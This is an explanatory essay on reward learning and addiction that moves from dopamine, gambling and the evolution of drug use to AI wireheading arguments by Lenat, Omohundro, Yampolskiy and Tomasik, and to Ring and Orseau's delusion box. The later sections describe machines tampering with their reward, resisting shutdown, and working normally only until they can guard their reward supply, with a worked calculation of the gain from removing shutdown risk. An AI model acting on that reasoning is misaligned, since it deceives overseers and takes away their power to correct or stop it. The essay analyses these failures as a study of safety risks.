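Redish's agent is model-free, and the drug harms it by inflating its stored values. Such inflation need not affect the choices of a model-based agent. Yet people with addictions plan, often skilfully. Redish deals with this by letting an "action" in his model stand for anything that moves a person closer to the drug, however complicated. This makes the model compatible with planning but doesn't explain how the planning works.

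The dopamine signal also blurs the boundary between model-free and model-based learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which making a particular reward less valuable immediately reduced the dopamine response to it. A purely model-free learner would lower the stored value only after experiencing the less valuable reward. The brain must therefore have used some knowledge of the animal's current state when it computed the error.

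*A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) moved away from a single cause and attributed addiction to several vulnerabilities in decision-making. On this view, a drug might make a habit too strong in one person and distort planning in another. The broader theory is more realistic but harder to refute, since evidence against one vulnerability doesn't rule out the others.

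### Gambling

Gambling is hard to explain with any theory that requires a drug to act on dopamine directly. In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association moved gambling disorder into the same category as drug addictions in its diagnostic manual, partly because gamblers also show craving, tolerance and withdrawal. A slot machine puts no chemical into the brain, so D should be zero and the value the player assigns to the machine should settle at its true average return, which is a loss.

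According to Clark, Redish and his colleagues revised the theory in 2007 to cover gambling by adding the idea that a large early win causes an enormous positive error. In one group of people with gambling disorder, 26 per cent reported a big win the first time they gambled, with an average win of $620. They were recalling events from long before, and memorable wins are easy to exaggerate.

An early win has little lasting effect by itself under the standard learning rule. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first win of $620 gives the game a value of 62. If the player then loses $5 on every play, the value falls below zero after 25 plays. For the win to have a lasting effect, something else must keep the losses from erasing it.

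The other part of the revision addresses this with what Redish calls *state splitting*. A gambler who loses may conclude that this was a different kind of situation, perhaps the wrong machine or an unlucky day. The loss then lowers the value of that situation only, and the value of "playing when I'm lucky" stays high. Gamblers do often explain away their losses. The learning rule can thus work correctly but on the learner's misleading description of the world.

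Other evidence suggests that gambling involves ordinary learning. Clark describes a brain-imaging experiment in which one group had practised a slot-machine game extensively. Compared with beginners, the practised players showed less activity in the striatum when they won and more while the reels were spinning. This is the same shift from reward to cue that Schultz found in monkeys, and it requires no artificial surge of dopamine.

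Rats can also persist with a choice that gets them less food on average. *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which rats chose between a small, certain amount of food and a larger amount that often failed to come. If the larger amount is five times the smaller one, it is the worse choice when it comes less than 20 per cent of the time, but rats kept choosing it at even lower odds. The same flash of light accompanied both wins and losses, and Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the light had become rewarding in itself. The rats may also have failed to notice the odds or been slow to drop an old habit.

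Gambling shows that people can develop what psychiatrists class as addiction without a drug-like boost to δ. This makes gambling a closer parallel than cocaine for most artificial agents, which normally can't change their own learning signal but can encounter misleading rewards. It doesn't show that gambling and drugs act on the brain in the same way. According to Clark, four brain-imaging studies found no overall shortage of D2 dopamine receptors in people with gambling disorder, although researchers regularly find one in people with drug addictions.

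### What does dopamine encode?

Redish's model assumes that dopamine carries the prediction error δ, but researchers now disagree about how far this is true. Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The resemblance is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons that connect to other regions often behave quite differently, and some seem to track movement or respond to punishment.

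Even in the nucleus accumbens, some results do not fit the standard equation. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine there rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, when δ should be zero. One explanation keeps the theory by assuming that value increases more and more steeply as the animal gets closer, so each step turns out slightly better than predicted and produces a small positive error. Other researchers interpret the rise as a signal of value or motivation.

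Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of equal value. The swap leaves the animal no better or worse off, so the error in predicted value should be zero. In other experiments, dopamine affected what animals learned about neutral events when no reward was involved. Dopamine may therefore signal several kinds of prediction error, including errors about what will happen next as well as how good it will be. A model-based agent would need errors about what will happen next to learn how its world works.

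*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, a 2020 paper, challenges the reading that Redish relies on. In three experiments, researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events followed which cues. The rats learned to connect the cues with the events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. According to the paper, earlier stimulation experiments had mostly not tested situations in which a natural prediction error would occur.

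Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed a larger change, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause. For example, an animal looking back from a drop of juice might find that a bell always came before it, even though the bell predicts juice only half the time. They argued that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflects this backward-looking learning and only sometimes resembles a prediction error.

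Supporters of prediction error can reply that many of the theory's failures are failures of its simplest version, which gives the animal a single running estimate of value and a crude description of its situation. Several groups have accounted for awkward results by modeling different dopamine neurons as tracking different values, or by letting the modeled animal distinguish more states. These revisions may well be correct, but they let the theory fit a wider range of recordings, which makes it harder to test.

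The dispute remained open in 2026. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, still treats learning as dopamine's main role. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either improve the standard model considerably or abandon it. They think some findings, especially on learning without reward, cannot be reconciled with a signal that carries only errors in value.

What dopamine signals matters for addiction because it affects what a user learns from a drug. If dopamine carries errors in predicted value, a surge inflates the learned value of taking the drug, as Redish proposed. If it mainly strengthens knowledge of what leads to what, a surge would make the user unusually quick to learn which people, places and actions lead to the drug. The user might then value the drug no more than before, but would recognize many more reminders of it and ways to get it.

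## Why humans evolved to find drugs rewarding

Drugs strongly affect the brain's reward circuits, which is puzzling because natural selection should have weakened the attraction to them. An animal that pursues a substance with little food value should leave fewer offspring than one that pursues food and mates. The usual explanation is *evolutionary mismatch*, in which a trait that helped its bearers in past environments harms them in a new one. Some anthropologists instead argue that people evolved to take small amounts of certain drugs because the drugs once helped them. The dispute is relevant to artificial agents because their reward functions also come from a process that may not have prepared them for the world they act in.

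### The mismatch account

On the evolutionary account, food and sex are rewarding because ancestors whose brains rewarded eating and mating left more descendants. The reward also depends on need. Hyman, in *Addiction: A Disease of Learning and Memory* (2005), notes that hunger makes the sight and smell of food more attractive and the food itself more pleasant. Addictive drugs act on the same circuits as food but meet no biological need.

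Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argued in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997) that drugs which produce positive emotions give a false signal of a benefit to fitness, or success in leaving descendants. The brain reacts as if the person had found something good for survival or reproduction, and the person can keep wanting the drug after the pleasure has gone.

Drugs that block unpleasant feelings are harder to explain. People often block pain, coughing and anxiety safely, even though these are defences. Nesse explains in *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse* that natural selection made such defences go off more often than necessary, like a smoke alarm, because a response such as a cough does little harm.

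The account also depends on drugs being too new for humans to have adapted to them through natural selection. *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’* (Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan, 2013) quotes Roy Wise, co-author of the 1985 experiment in which most rats with unlimited cocaine died. Wise called addiction a recent phenomenon that depends largely on controlled fire for smoking, the hypodermic syringe, and the cork and bottle for storing alcohol. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) adds distillation and drug purification. The syringe dates from the 1850s, roughly seven human generations ago. Fire is a weaker example, because people may have smoked plants for hundreds of thousands of years.

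*Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) quotes supporters of the novelty account as saying that hundreds of generations of exposure to drugs would probably have made people resistant to them. Evidence of such long exposure would therefore count against the account.

### Drugs as plant poisons

Plants make nicotine, cocaine and morphine as defences against animals that would eat them. Many plant poisons imitate the chemical messengers that animals' nerves use. The evidence for defence is clearest for nicotine. When researchers engineered wild tobacco to make less of it, the plants lost about three times as much leaf to animals. Other researchers treated tobacco plants to make them produce more nicotine and other defensive chemicals. Mammals ate less of the treated plants, but when no animals attacked, these plants produced 26 per cent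 less seed than untreated ones. Tobacco plants are unlikely to have evolved to make nicotine despite this loss of seed if it attracted the animals that eat them. Yet tobacco appeals to people, and Sullivan and colleagues call this conflict the *paradox of drug reward*.

The liver provides evidence of humans' long exposure to plant poisons. In mammals, the cytochrome P450 family of enzymes starts breaking down over 90 per cent of the drugs and other foreign chemicals that enter the body. The family expanded after plants and animals moved onto land about 400 million years ago. If people had stopped consuming plant poisons, mutations would gradually have disabled the enzymes that break them down, but these enzymes still work in most people.

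Genetic variation gives further evidence. Researchers sequenced 11 of the genes in 93 people of varied ancestry and compared mutations that alter the enzyme with those that don't. If altering the enzyme made no difference to survival, the ratio of the first kind to the second would be about 1. It was 0.27 across all the genes and 0.08 for the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine, so selection has apparently removed most of the mutations that changed these enzymes.

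The genes are good evidence that people have long eaten poisonous plants, but weaker evidence that they have long taken the drugs in question. Each enzyme breaks down many chemicals, and even Hagen and colleagues describe human exposure to nicotine as new in evolutionary terms. There is a more specific clue for opiates and amphetamine-like drugs. Many people in Turkey, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia have extra copies of a gene for an enzyme that acts on both. The opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, a leaf with amphetamine-like effects, but a few such matches could easily be coincidence.

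Better detoxification also does not necessarily make a drug less appealing. Selection could have protected people from poisoning without changing their reward circuits, although sustained exposure would have allowed selection to act on the brain as well.

Supporters of the mismatch account can reply that the strength of drugs and the way people take them have changed. Sullivan and colleagues answer that wild tobacco generally contains more nicotine than commercial tobacco, and that people in pre-industrial societies could free a drug chemically and absorb it through the cheek, so that it reached the blood without first passing through the liver. They also point out that new smokers usually feel sick, which does not falsely signal a benefit. That last objection is strong if drugs mislead the brain through pleasure, but weaker if they act on wanting or learning, since nicotine releases dopamine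 and is highly addictive even though it produces little euphoria.

Sullivan and colleagues accept that heroin may be a real evolutionary mismatch, but consider it a poor model for drug use in general because so few people take it. In an American survey from 2004, 0.2 per cent of people had used heroin in the past year and 2.4 per cent cocaine, compared with 11 per cent for cannabis and 34 per cent for tobacco. However, a theory based on the most common drugs may not explain the drugs whose effects are most like stimulating the brain with an electrode.

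### The neurotoxin-regulation model

Sullivan and Hagen argued in *Psychotropic substance-seeking* (2002) that the relationship between people and psychoactive plants goes back millions of years. In the neurotoxin-regulation model, Hagen and colleagues propose that people seek out these plants because the brain evolved to take in small amounts of nerve poison when the benefit exceeds the harm, much as the appetite for salt controls how much sodium an animal eats. The main benefit they suggest is protection against parasitic worms, which infect over a third of the world's people. Worms also have nervous systems, and a dose that a person can tolerate may do the worms more harm.

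The tobacco hornworm, for example, is a caterpillar that eats tobacco leaves. Nicotine in its food makes a healthy caterpillar digest less efficiently, but it also protects the caterpillar from a parasitic wasp. Caterpillars that already had the parasite made better use of their food when it contained nicotine, so nicotine was worth eating only when the parasite was present.

Nicotine, arecoline (the drug in betel nut) and THC (the main drug in cannabis) all act against parasitic worms, and some farmers still use tobacco to deworm livestock. When the nicotine content of their cigarettes changes, smokers adjust how they smoke, which keeps the level in their blood fairly steady. Hagen and colleagues see this as a sign that the body regulates its nicotine intake. But smokers trying to avoid both withdrawal and nausea would do the same, and homeostatic models of addiction predict this behavior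 without assuming that worms played any evolutionary role.

Direct evidence in people was thin in 2008, when Sullivan and colleagues knew of no quantitative study of nicotine or arecoline as a treatment for human worms. Infection slows the breakdown of many drugs, which would leave more of a useful poison in the blood, but the pattern is less clear for the enzyme that breaks down nicotine. If the model is right, people with worms will use more tobacco, and curing the worms will reduce their use. These predictions would be good tests because the mismatch account gives no reason to expect either result.

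### Age and sex

Nerve poisons can damage a developing brain, so the model predicts that children will avoid drugs. In a survey of 85,052 drug users in many countries, almost none reported starting before the age of 10, and nearly all had started by 20. Hagen and colleagues found support for these reports in American blood tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. A smoker usually has about 100 nanograms per millilitre. Nearly a fifth of the 5,932 children aged 3 to 10 lived with a smoker, but 99.4 per cent of the children had 10 or less, a level that other people's smoke could explain.

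Hagen and colleagues argue that if the mismatch account were right, children should like drugs, since they love sugar and their reward circuits evidently work. Adults keep drugs away from children, which could explain why children don't use them, but Hagen and colleagues point out that American children drink very little coffee until adolescence, though it is legal for them. Children also taste some bitter substances more strongly than adults do, and their wariness of new foods peaks between the ages of 2 and 6.

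Bitterness alone could explain most of this, however. Children's aversion to bitter things is different from a mechanism for seeking out useful doses, and it is consistent with both accounts. Parents may also discourage children from drinking coffee even though no law forbids it. American children get about as much caffeine from soft drinks as adults do, though they may drink them for the sugar. The two accounts differ on whether a child's brain would find a drug rewarding if taste were not a deterrent, and researchers could not ethically test this by giving children addictive drugs.

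The model also predicts that women of childbearing age will take fewer drugs than men, because a poison can reach a fetus or a nursing baby. Men smoke more than women in almost every country. In a large Korean study, cotinine tests, which corrected for the many women who had denied smoking, showed that 50.0 per cent of men and 13.9 per cent of women smoked. Women also break down nicotine faster than men, and faster still during pregnancy, but the difference disappears after menopause. One would expect this timing from a defence that protects the fetus.

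Other findings fit less well. One study found pregnant women less sensitive to the bitterness of caffeine, and men break down some other drugs faster than women do. The gap between the sexes in drinking and smoking has narrowed among younger people in several countries, much too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Hagen and colleagues suggest that contraception may have contributed, since women can now take drugs with less risk to a baby, but changing social attitudes seem at least as likely. There is also some tension within the model, because if smokers aim for a steady level of nicotine, women who clear it faster should smoke more, not less. Hagen and colleagues say the evidence on sex differences is enough to propose their explanation but not to conclude it is right.

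### Fermenting fruit

Yeasts produce alcohol as they feed on the sugar in ripe fruit, so it is not a plant poison. It contains about 7 calories per gram, compared with 4 for glucose. In 2000 the biologist Robert Dudley proposed that fruit-eating primates evolved an attraction to alcohol because its smell and taste led them to ripe fruit. The attraction was useful while alcohol came in small amounts inside food, and became dangerous once people could brew and distil it.

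In 2015, Matthew Carrigan and colleagues found genetic evidence for part of this story by reconstructing ancient versions of an enzyme that breaks down alcohol in the digestive tract. They found that a single mutation about 10 million years ago had made the enzyme roughly 40 times better at breaking down alcohol. The mutation occurred in an ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, perhaps when that ancestor was spending more time on the ground, where fallen fruit ferments. Like the liver enzymes, it is evidence of exposure but not of attraction, because an ape that ate fallen fruit for the sugar would have benefited from the mutation even if it disliked the alcohol.

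### Which account fits which drug

Alcohol probably fits Dudley's hypothesis best, with mismatch explaining the harm from spirits. Injected heroin is the clearest case of drug mismatch, since both the drug and the route are new. For cocaine, an account that combines past benefit with mismatch seems more plausible. *Sugar addiction* argues that small doses of toxic plants, such as chewed coca leaves, once helped people cope with fatigue, and that processing then made the drugs stronger much faster than the brain could change. Caroline Davis similarly argues that drugs from the opium poppy and coca leaf once aided health and survival.

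Nicotine is the best case for the neurotoxin-regulation model because it is bitter, makes new users ill and acts against parasitic worms. But Sullivan and colleagues accept that in rich countries, where people live long and have few worms, tobacco's harm to health now outweighs any protection from parasites. So even on their account, modern smoking is a kind of mismatch. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the brain evolved with drugs or without them.

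The anthropologists also limit their argument to why people start taking drugs. A mechanism that carefully regulates nicotine does little to explain why so many smokers can't stop, and a larger share of users become dependent on nicotine than on alcohol or cocaine. The mismatch account explains addiction better, because it allows for a signal that the brain cannot correct. An electrode is an even clearer case of mismatch than heroin, because rats' ancestors never encountered one.

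### Searching for a reward function

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but the animals themselves pursue food, warmth and sex. Selection therefore shapes the brain's reward signals roughly as a designer shapes an artificial agent's reward function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used a simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* to find which reward functions give agents the highest fitness.

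Their agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The locations varied from one life to the next. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The agents learned by trial and error over lives of 75,000 steps. The best function gave these rewards:

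| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst did not reduce fitness directly. Every function that beat the best one based only on fitness included a penalty of this kind. The likely reason is that an agent with no reward for drinking had to find out by trial and error that a trip to the water would later let it eat, while the penalty gave it immediate feedback. (The difference between the two rewards for being fed matters little, because the agent was rarely in either state.)

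The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some functions rewarded avoiding thirst so heavily that the agents drank plenty but ate too little. Rewarding a proxy for fitness worked better than rewarding fitness itself, but only when the penalty was within a narrow range.

Many animal rewards are similarly indirect. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues mention hungry rats that explore a new space instead of eating, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window. They argue that evolution built in these rewards because exploring helped animals reproduce, and that rewards differ only in how directly they relate to reproductive success.

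### When the environment changes

The best reward function in the grid relied on the fact that thirst prevents eating, which was true in every life. The locations of food and water varied, so the agent learned them itself. A proxy chosen this way is reliable only while the rules that made it useful stay the same.

Suppose someone added a tile that made the agent's hunger reading show "fed" when it had not eaten. The agent would get a reward of 0.5 or 1.0 for every step it stood there, far more than it could get by walking between food and water. It would learn to stay on the tile, and its fitness, measured in real meals, would stop rising. The search would not have prevented this, because no agent in it ever encountered such a tile.

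Including the tile in the search would not have been enough either, because all 3,240 functions depended only on the hunger and thirst readings and could not distinguish a false reading from a meal. A better function would have needed another input, such as whether the agent had eaten. Similarly, long exposure to drugs can produce resistance only if some individuals have a heritable trait that helps them resist.

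Singh and colleagues used an external score to pick the best reward function, which natural selection does not do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a simulation closer to natural selection. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns during its life. Births and deaths depend on age and stored energy, so a reward function spreads only if the agents that carry it survive and reproduce.

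Another approach is to let rewards change during an agent's lifetime. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, argues that fixed reward functions can limit how well agents adapt, and uses a simplified ecosystem to test an algorithm that updates rewards through learning and expectation. This could help when food moves or becomes scarce. It might not help with the false hunger reading, because an agent that used corrupted readings to update its rewards could end up valuing the tile even more.

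### Natural selection compared with a designer

Natural selection can't change a person's reward circuits when that person first takes heroin. It can only have produced safeguards beforehand, such as nausea, a dislike of bitter tastes and a feeling of fullness. A designer who sees an artificial agent standing on a tile to collect unintended reward can remove the tile, change the reward function and retrain the agent, then copy the repaired version everywhere. A designer can also anticipate the problem, whereas selection acts only on what has already affected survival and reproduction.

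Selection is also very slow when a problem affects few individuals. Suppose heroin prevented 0.2 per cent of people from having any children, and a gene gave complete resistance to it. Carriers of the gene would average only about 0.2 per cent more children than non-carriers. In a simple model where each child's version of the gene comes from one parent, a resistance gene that began in one person in 10,000 would take about 4,600 generations to reach half the population, or 115,000 years at 25 years per generation.

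These differences seem to make machines easier to protect than people, but designers have to rely on measurements, and an agent that corrupts those measurements may appear to be doing well. In natural selection, a false feeling of success gives an animal no advantage, because selection depends on how many descendants it actually leaves. Retraining an agent helps only if somebody notices the problem, and it can make things worse if the new training uses the same corrupted score.

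Selection also works on populations, which can survive the failure of many individuals. If many artificial agents had to compete for resources to copy themselves, those that collected false reward instead of working would tend to die out. This is relevant to the writer Brian Tomasik's argument that wireheading may be rare. A company that trains a single system and uses it everywhere has no other systems to rely on if that one fails.

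## What AI writers inferred from rats and addicts

Writers on AI have argued by analogy from rats and addicts. Brains learn from reward, and some animals and people pursue an artificial reward even when it does them great harm. Many machines also learn from reward, so they might do the same. Such an argument can show that something is possible and suggest what to test. It can also refute a sweeping claim, since one person who turns down heroin shows that an intelligent agent doesn't always take an available shortcut. It can't show how often machines will behave like addicts, and it is weaker where the machine differs from the animal in ways that affect the behaviour.

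### Yudkowsky and Eurisko

One of the earliest cases in this literature is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. It looked for discoveries by writing and revising its own rules of thumb, and it scored each rule by its contribution to valuable discoveries. One rule soon had nearly the highest possible score, 999, and Lenat's team couldn't see at first what was so good about it. They found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat solved the problem by moving some of the code to a protected level that the rules could not change.

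Yudkowsky, who quotes Lenat's account, called this kind of failure the oldest problem in his field. But he used biology mainly to warn against comparing machines with animals. He argued that evolution gave animals pain and pleasure, but that a machine can correct its mistakes without either. If an AI crossing a room gets distracted and slips on a banana peel, it can work out that the distraction delayed it and give less priority to whatever distracted it. The AI makes this correction to get across the room, so it has no reason to seek the correction for its own sake.

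Yudkowsky predicted that a moderately mature AI would recognise tampering with its goals as harmful to those goals. He proposed that an AI that could not yet predict the effects of changing its goal system should treat any such change as forbidden.

### Omohundro's chess machine

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, describes a chess program that keeps count of its wins. If the program's goal is to make the count as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. Omohundro explicitly likened this to a rat pressing the lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. If the goal is to win games, changing the count doesn't help, because the count is only a record.

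Omohundro therefore expected well-designed machines to avoid wireheading, unlike the rats. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the paper behind the talk in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). Omohundro argued there that a chess machine would work hard to avoid wireheading, because it would predict from its model of itself that it would win fewer games if it were busy increasing its count of wins.

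Omohundro also predicted that the chess machine would try to acquire resources and would resist being turned off, because it can't win games when it is off. He based these predictions on the economic theory of rational choice, not on rats. They would apply equally to a machine whose only goal was a higher count, since it can't increase the count when it is off.

*AI prediction case study 5* treats people as possible counterexamples to Omohundro's claim that almost any intelligent agent would try to become more rational. People don't often try to, and some deliberately avoid it. A defender could reply that people can't rewrite their own minds, so their behaviour is weak evidence about machines that can.

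### Yampolskiy's list of failures

Yampolskiy relied much more on the natural cases. He counted drugs from caffeine to heroin as human wireheading, then widened the term to include forging money, cheating in exams and sex with contraception. The wider definition makes wireheading look very common, but it also makes the comparison loose, because a forger uses false money to buy real food and has reward circuits that work normally.

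His paper lists many ways a machine might fail. A machine with a reward button would quickly learn to simulate the button press. It might change its code so that an ordinary action earned a million points instead of one, or kill people who could interfere with its reward. It might turn all the matter in the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. He took many of these scenarios from other writers, and both his examples of wireheading by a real machine came from Eurisko.

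In some of the scenarios, a machine ordered to make everyone happy drugs them, perhaps with a daily mixture of cocaine, methamphetamine, nicotine and other drugs. Yampolskiy calls this *perverse instantiation*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for carrying out an instruction literally in a way that nobody wanted. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) says that Bostrom applied the term in 2014 to an AI that corrupts the source of its reward. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another, so that the machine would gain nothing by drugging people if they would have objected beforehand. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses the research on wanting and liking to argue that people desire more than pleasure, so programming an AI to maximise pleasure would not make it safe.

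Yampolskiy overstated the animal evidence. He wrote that self-stimulation made the rats lose all interest in food, water, sleep and sex and led to their early death. But some rats that could stimulate themselves around the clock still slept and survived, and the ones that neglected food could eat only during a short daily session. The Next Web also points out that no rats died in the original experiments of the 1950s. Omohundro overstated the evidence too when he wrote that the rats refused food and sex and pressed the button all the time.

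Yampolskiy also described the appetite for direct stimulation as apparently insatiable, although rats with electrodes in the septal area slowed considerably over a full day. These errors make neglect look like an automatic effect of a strong artificial reward, when it depended heavily on the feeding schedule and the position of the electrode.

### Predictions to check

These writings contain several separate predictions, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

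| Prediction | Natural case | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable learners will find the shortcut | Rats learn to press the lever | Agents that could take the shortcut do not |
| They will neglect their task | Some rats and addicts neglect food or family | Agents use the shortcut but keep working |
| They will resist interruption | Patient B-19 protested when staff took his device away | Agents let people remove the shortcut |
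| They will become passive | A person in the middle of a high does little | Agents keep acting to protect or increase their reward |
| They will become dangerous | Some addicts steal to pay for drugs | Agents do nothing more once they control their reward |

The natural cases only weakly support the first prediction, because the experimenters supplied the shortcut. The second prediction is plausible but far from certain, since rats often chose sweet water or company over drugs. A person can want to be stopped and still resist it, as the woman with the thalamic electrode did, but an agent with a single goal would have no such conflict about being interrupted.

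### Idle or dangerous

Yampolskiy reports a belief that any machine able to understand and change itself would stop doing useful work, because it could give itself reward directly. Nobody would have a reason to pay for such a machine. Lenat's program Eurisko sometimes behaved like this. He would leave it running overnight and find in the morning that it had changed its rules to value avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries. It could meet that standard by doing nothing, which was useless but harmless.

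Tyler argues in *The Wirehead Problem* that wireheads can be dangerous because maintaining an artificial reward may take effort. Heroin users need money for their next dose, which can lead to crime and violence. A machine would need electricity, working hardware and people who didn't switch it off.

A contributor to the forum thread *AGI and Wireheading* suggests that people can't think clearly during an intense high because a flood of dopamine disrupts normal thinking. The contributor treats this as a possible reason for optimism, but concludes only that a wireheading AI might or might not be dangerous. A machine need not have this weakness, since a planning program can compare actions just as well when the reward is a million as when it is 1, although very large rewards can disrupt the training of some neural networks. Even people with addictions can plan carefully between doses.

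How far a machine would go to protect its reward depends partly on its discount factor, γ. Suppose a machine has already seized its reward signal and gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, its total discounted reward is 100. If there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that somebody will switch it off permanently, the expected total falls to about 50. The machine could nearly double its expected reward by removing that risk, even though it can't get any more reward per step. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 2.00 and 1.98, so it would have almost no reason to remove the risk.

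A machine is therefore most likely to become idle if it is impatient or cannot affect the people who might switch it off. A patient and capable machine would have reason to guard its supply of reward. If it expected people to switch it off as soon as it stopped working, it might also work normally until it could protect that supply. The same machine could then be dangerous while securing its reward and idle afterwards.

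### Why wireheading may be uncommon

Tomasik (2014) argues that many agents would not wirehead because they are either too simple to know how or capable enough to see why they shouldn't. A simple learner can gain control of its reward only by accident. For example, a light-seeking robot might press itself against a bulb and would generally just stay stuck there. A more capable agent with goals about the outside world would foresee that false reward would stop it from achieving them.

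The argument depends on which values the agent uses to judge the change. It will agree to rewrite its reward only if it judges by the values it will have afterward rather than its present ones, because the new values give everything the highest score.

Tomasik illustrates this by adapting the philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine* into a device that would make a person believe that everyone they care about was perfectly happy. In one example, a parent gives a weight of 1 to their own happiness and 0.5 to that of each of their two children. If the parent's happiness is 5 and each child's is 8, the weighted total is 13. The machine would raise the parent's happiness to 10, but if neglect reduced each child's to 2, the total would fall to 12. A parent who foresaw this would refuse the machine, even though they would feel better inside it and notice nothing wrong.

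In a 2011 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Hibbard wrote that most people avoid drugs that they know will powerfully alter how they evaluate their goals. He argued that artificial agents could do the same if designers defined the agents' goals in terms of a model of the outside world. But foresight is only part of the reason people refuse drugs. Price, the law and family disapproval also deter them, as they seem to have deterred soldiers returning from Vietnam. A machine might face no comparable deterrents.

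Yampolskiy's main objection is that foresight is imperfect. Yudkowsky had argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, but Yampolskiy replied that a real agent wouldn't know exactly what the pill did. If an agent judged changes to its reward function correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would reach 50 per cent after 69 decisions. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second and so go astray almost immediately.

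That conclusion doesn't follow, because few of those decisions need to involve changing the agent's reward function, and some mistakes would be rejections of safe changes. An agent that followed Yudkowsky's rule against changes it couldn't predict would also take fewer risks. But the objection does show that an agent may fail to keep its goals even if it wants to.

Yampolskiy argues that people use drugs because they have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so those with a strong purpose are less likely to wirehead. His examples, Gandhi and Mother Teresa, are not representative of people in general. The surveys in which many people gave up drugs for their families support his claim better.

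Tomasik's two reasons do not apply to a capable planner whose only goal is a high reported reward. Such an agent knows how to rewrite its reward and has no outside goal to lose. Tomasik recognises this case and calls his conclusion uncertain, partly because he had heard of AIs that did wirehead. It is unclear whether training would produce such a planner, since the researcher Alex Turner has argued that learning from reward need not make an agent want reward.

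### AI failures as psychological disorders

In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed that engineers treat harmful behaviour in an AI system as a psychological disorder, because advanced systems may become too complex to analyse in full. On this view, wireheading could appear as delusion or addiction, and an agent given extremely negative rewards during training might develop something like depression or post-traumatic stress.

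To diagnose a disorder, engineers would first look for statistically unusual behaviour, then identify the disorder from a catalogue modelled on the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They could also question the system, as a psychiatrist interviews a patient, or examine its internal states, much as a doctor uses a brain scan.

Behzadan and colleagues suggest two treatments for cases where engineers don't want to reset a system and lose what it has learned. One is to retrain it in a controlled environment, which they compare to behavioural therapy. The other is to adjust the reward signal from outside, as antipsychotic drugs alter the effects of dopamine. They warn that even a small intervention can have unexpected results. Deleting harmful experiences from an agent's memory, for example, might make its behaviour worse.

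The proposal gives engineers a practical list of things to look for but doesn't explain why the behaviour occurs. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, began to test the idea by applying a computational model of drug addiction to wireheading.

The medical comparison is least helpful for an agent that simply maximises its reported reward. Psychiatrists often identify a disorder partly by the distress it causes or by how far a person's behaviour departs from the norm. A wireheading agent may feel no distress, and if a company runs thousands of identical copies, all of them may behave the same way. The agent is also not malfunctioning by the standard of its own goal. Adjusting its reward from outside may fail too, because an agent that controls its reward signal can undo the adjustment.

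## Formal arguments that reward-maximising agents take over their reward

An analogy with addicts can suggest that machines might take over their own reward, and a formal argument can show when this is an agent's best policy. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but researchers can use an agent with unlimited computing power to study what a goal implies without the effects of poor planning.

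### The delusion box

The *delusion box* is between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box, and this program converts the world's output into the agent's observations. Initially, the box passes everything through unchanged. The box represents anything close enough for an agent to tamper with, such as the hardware that delivers its reward.

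Ring and Orseau compared four agents, which differ mainly in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Observed reward over a fixed number of steps | Yes, to set its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing as soon as possible that it has reached a goal | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce an easily predictable stream |
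| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently |

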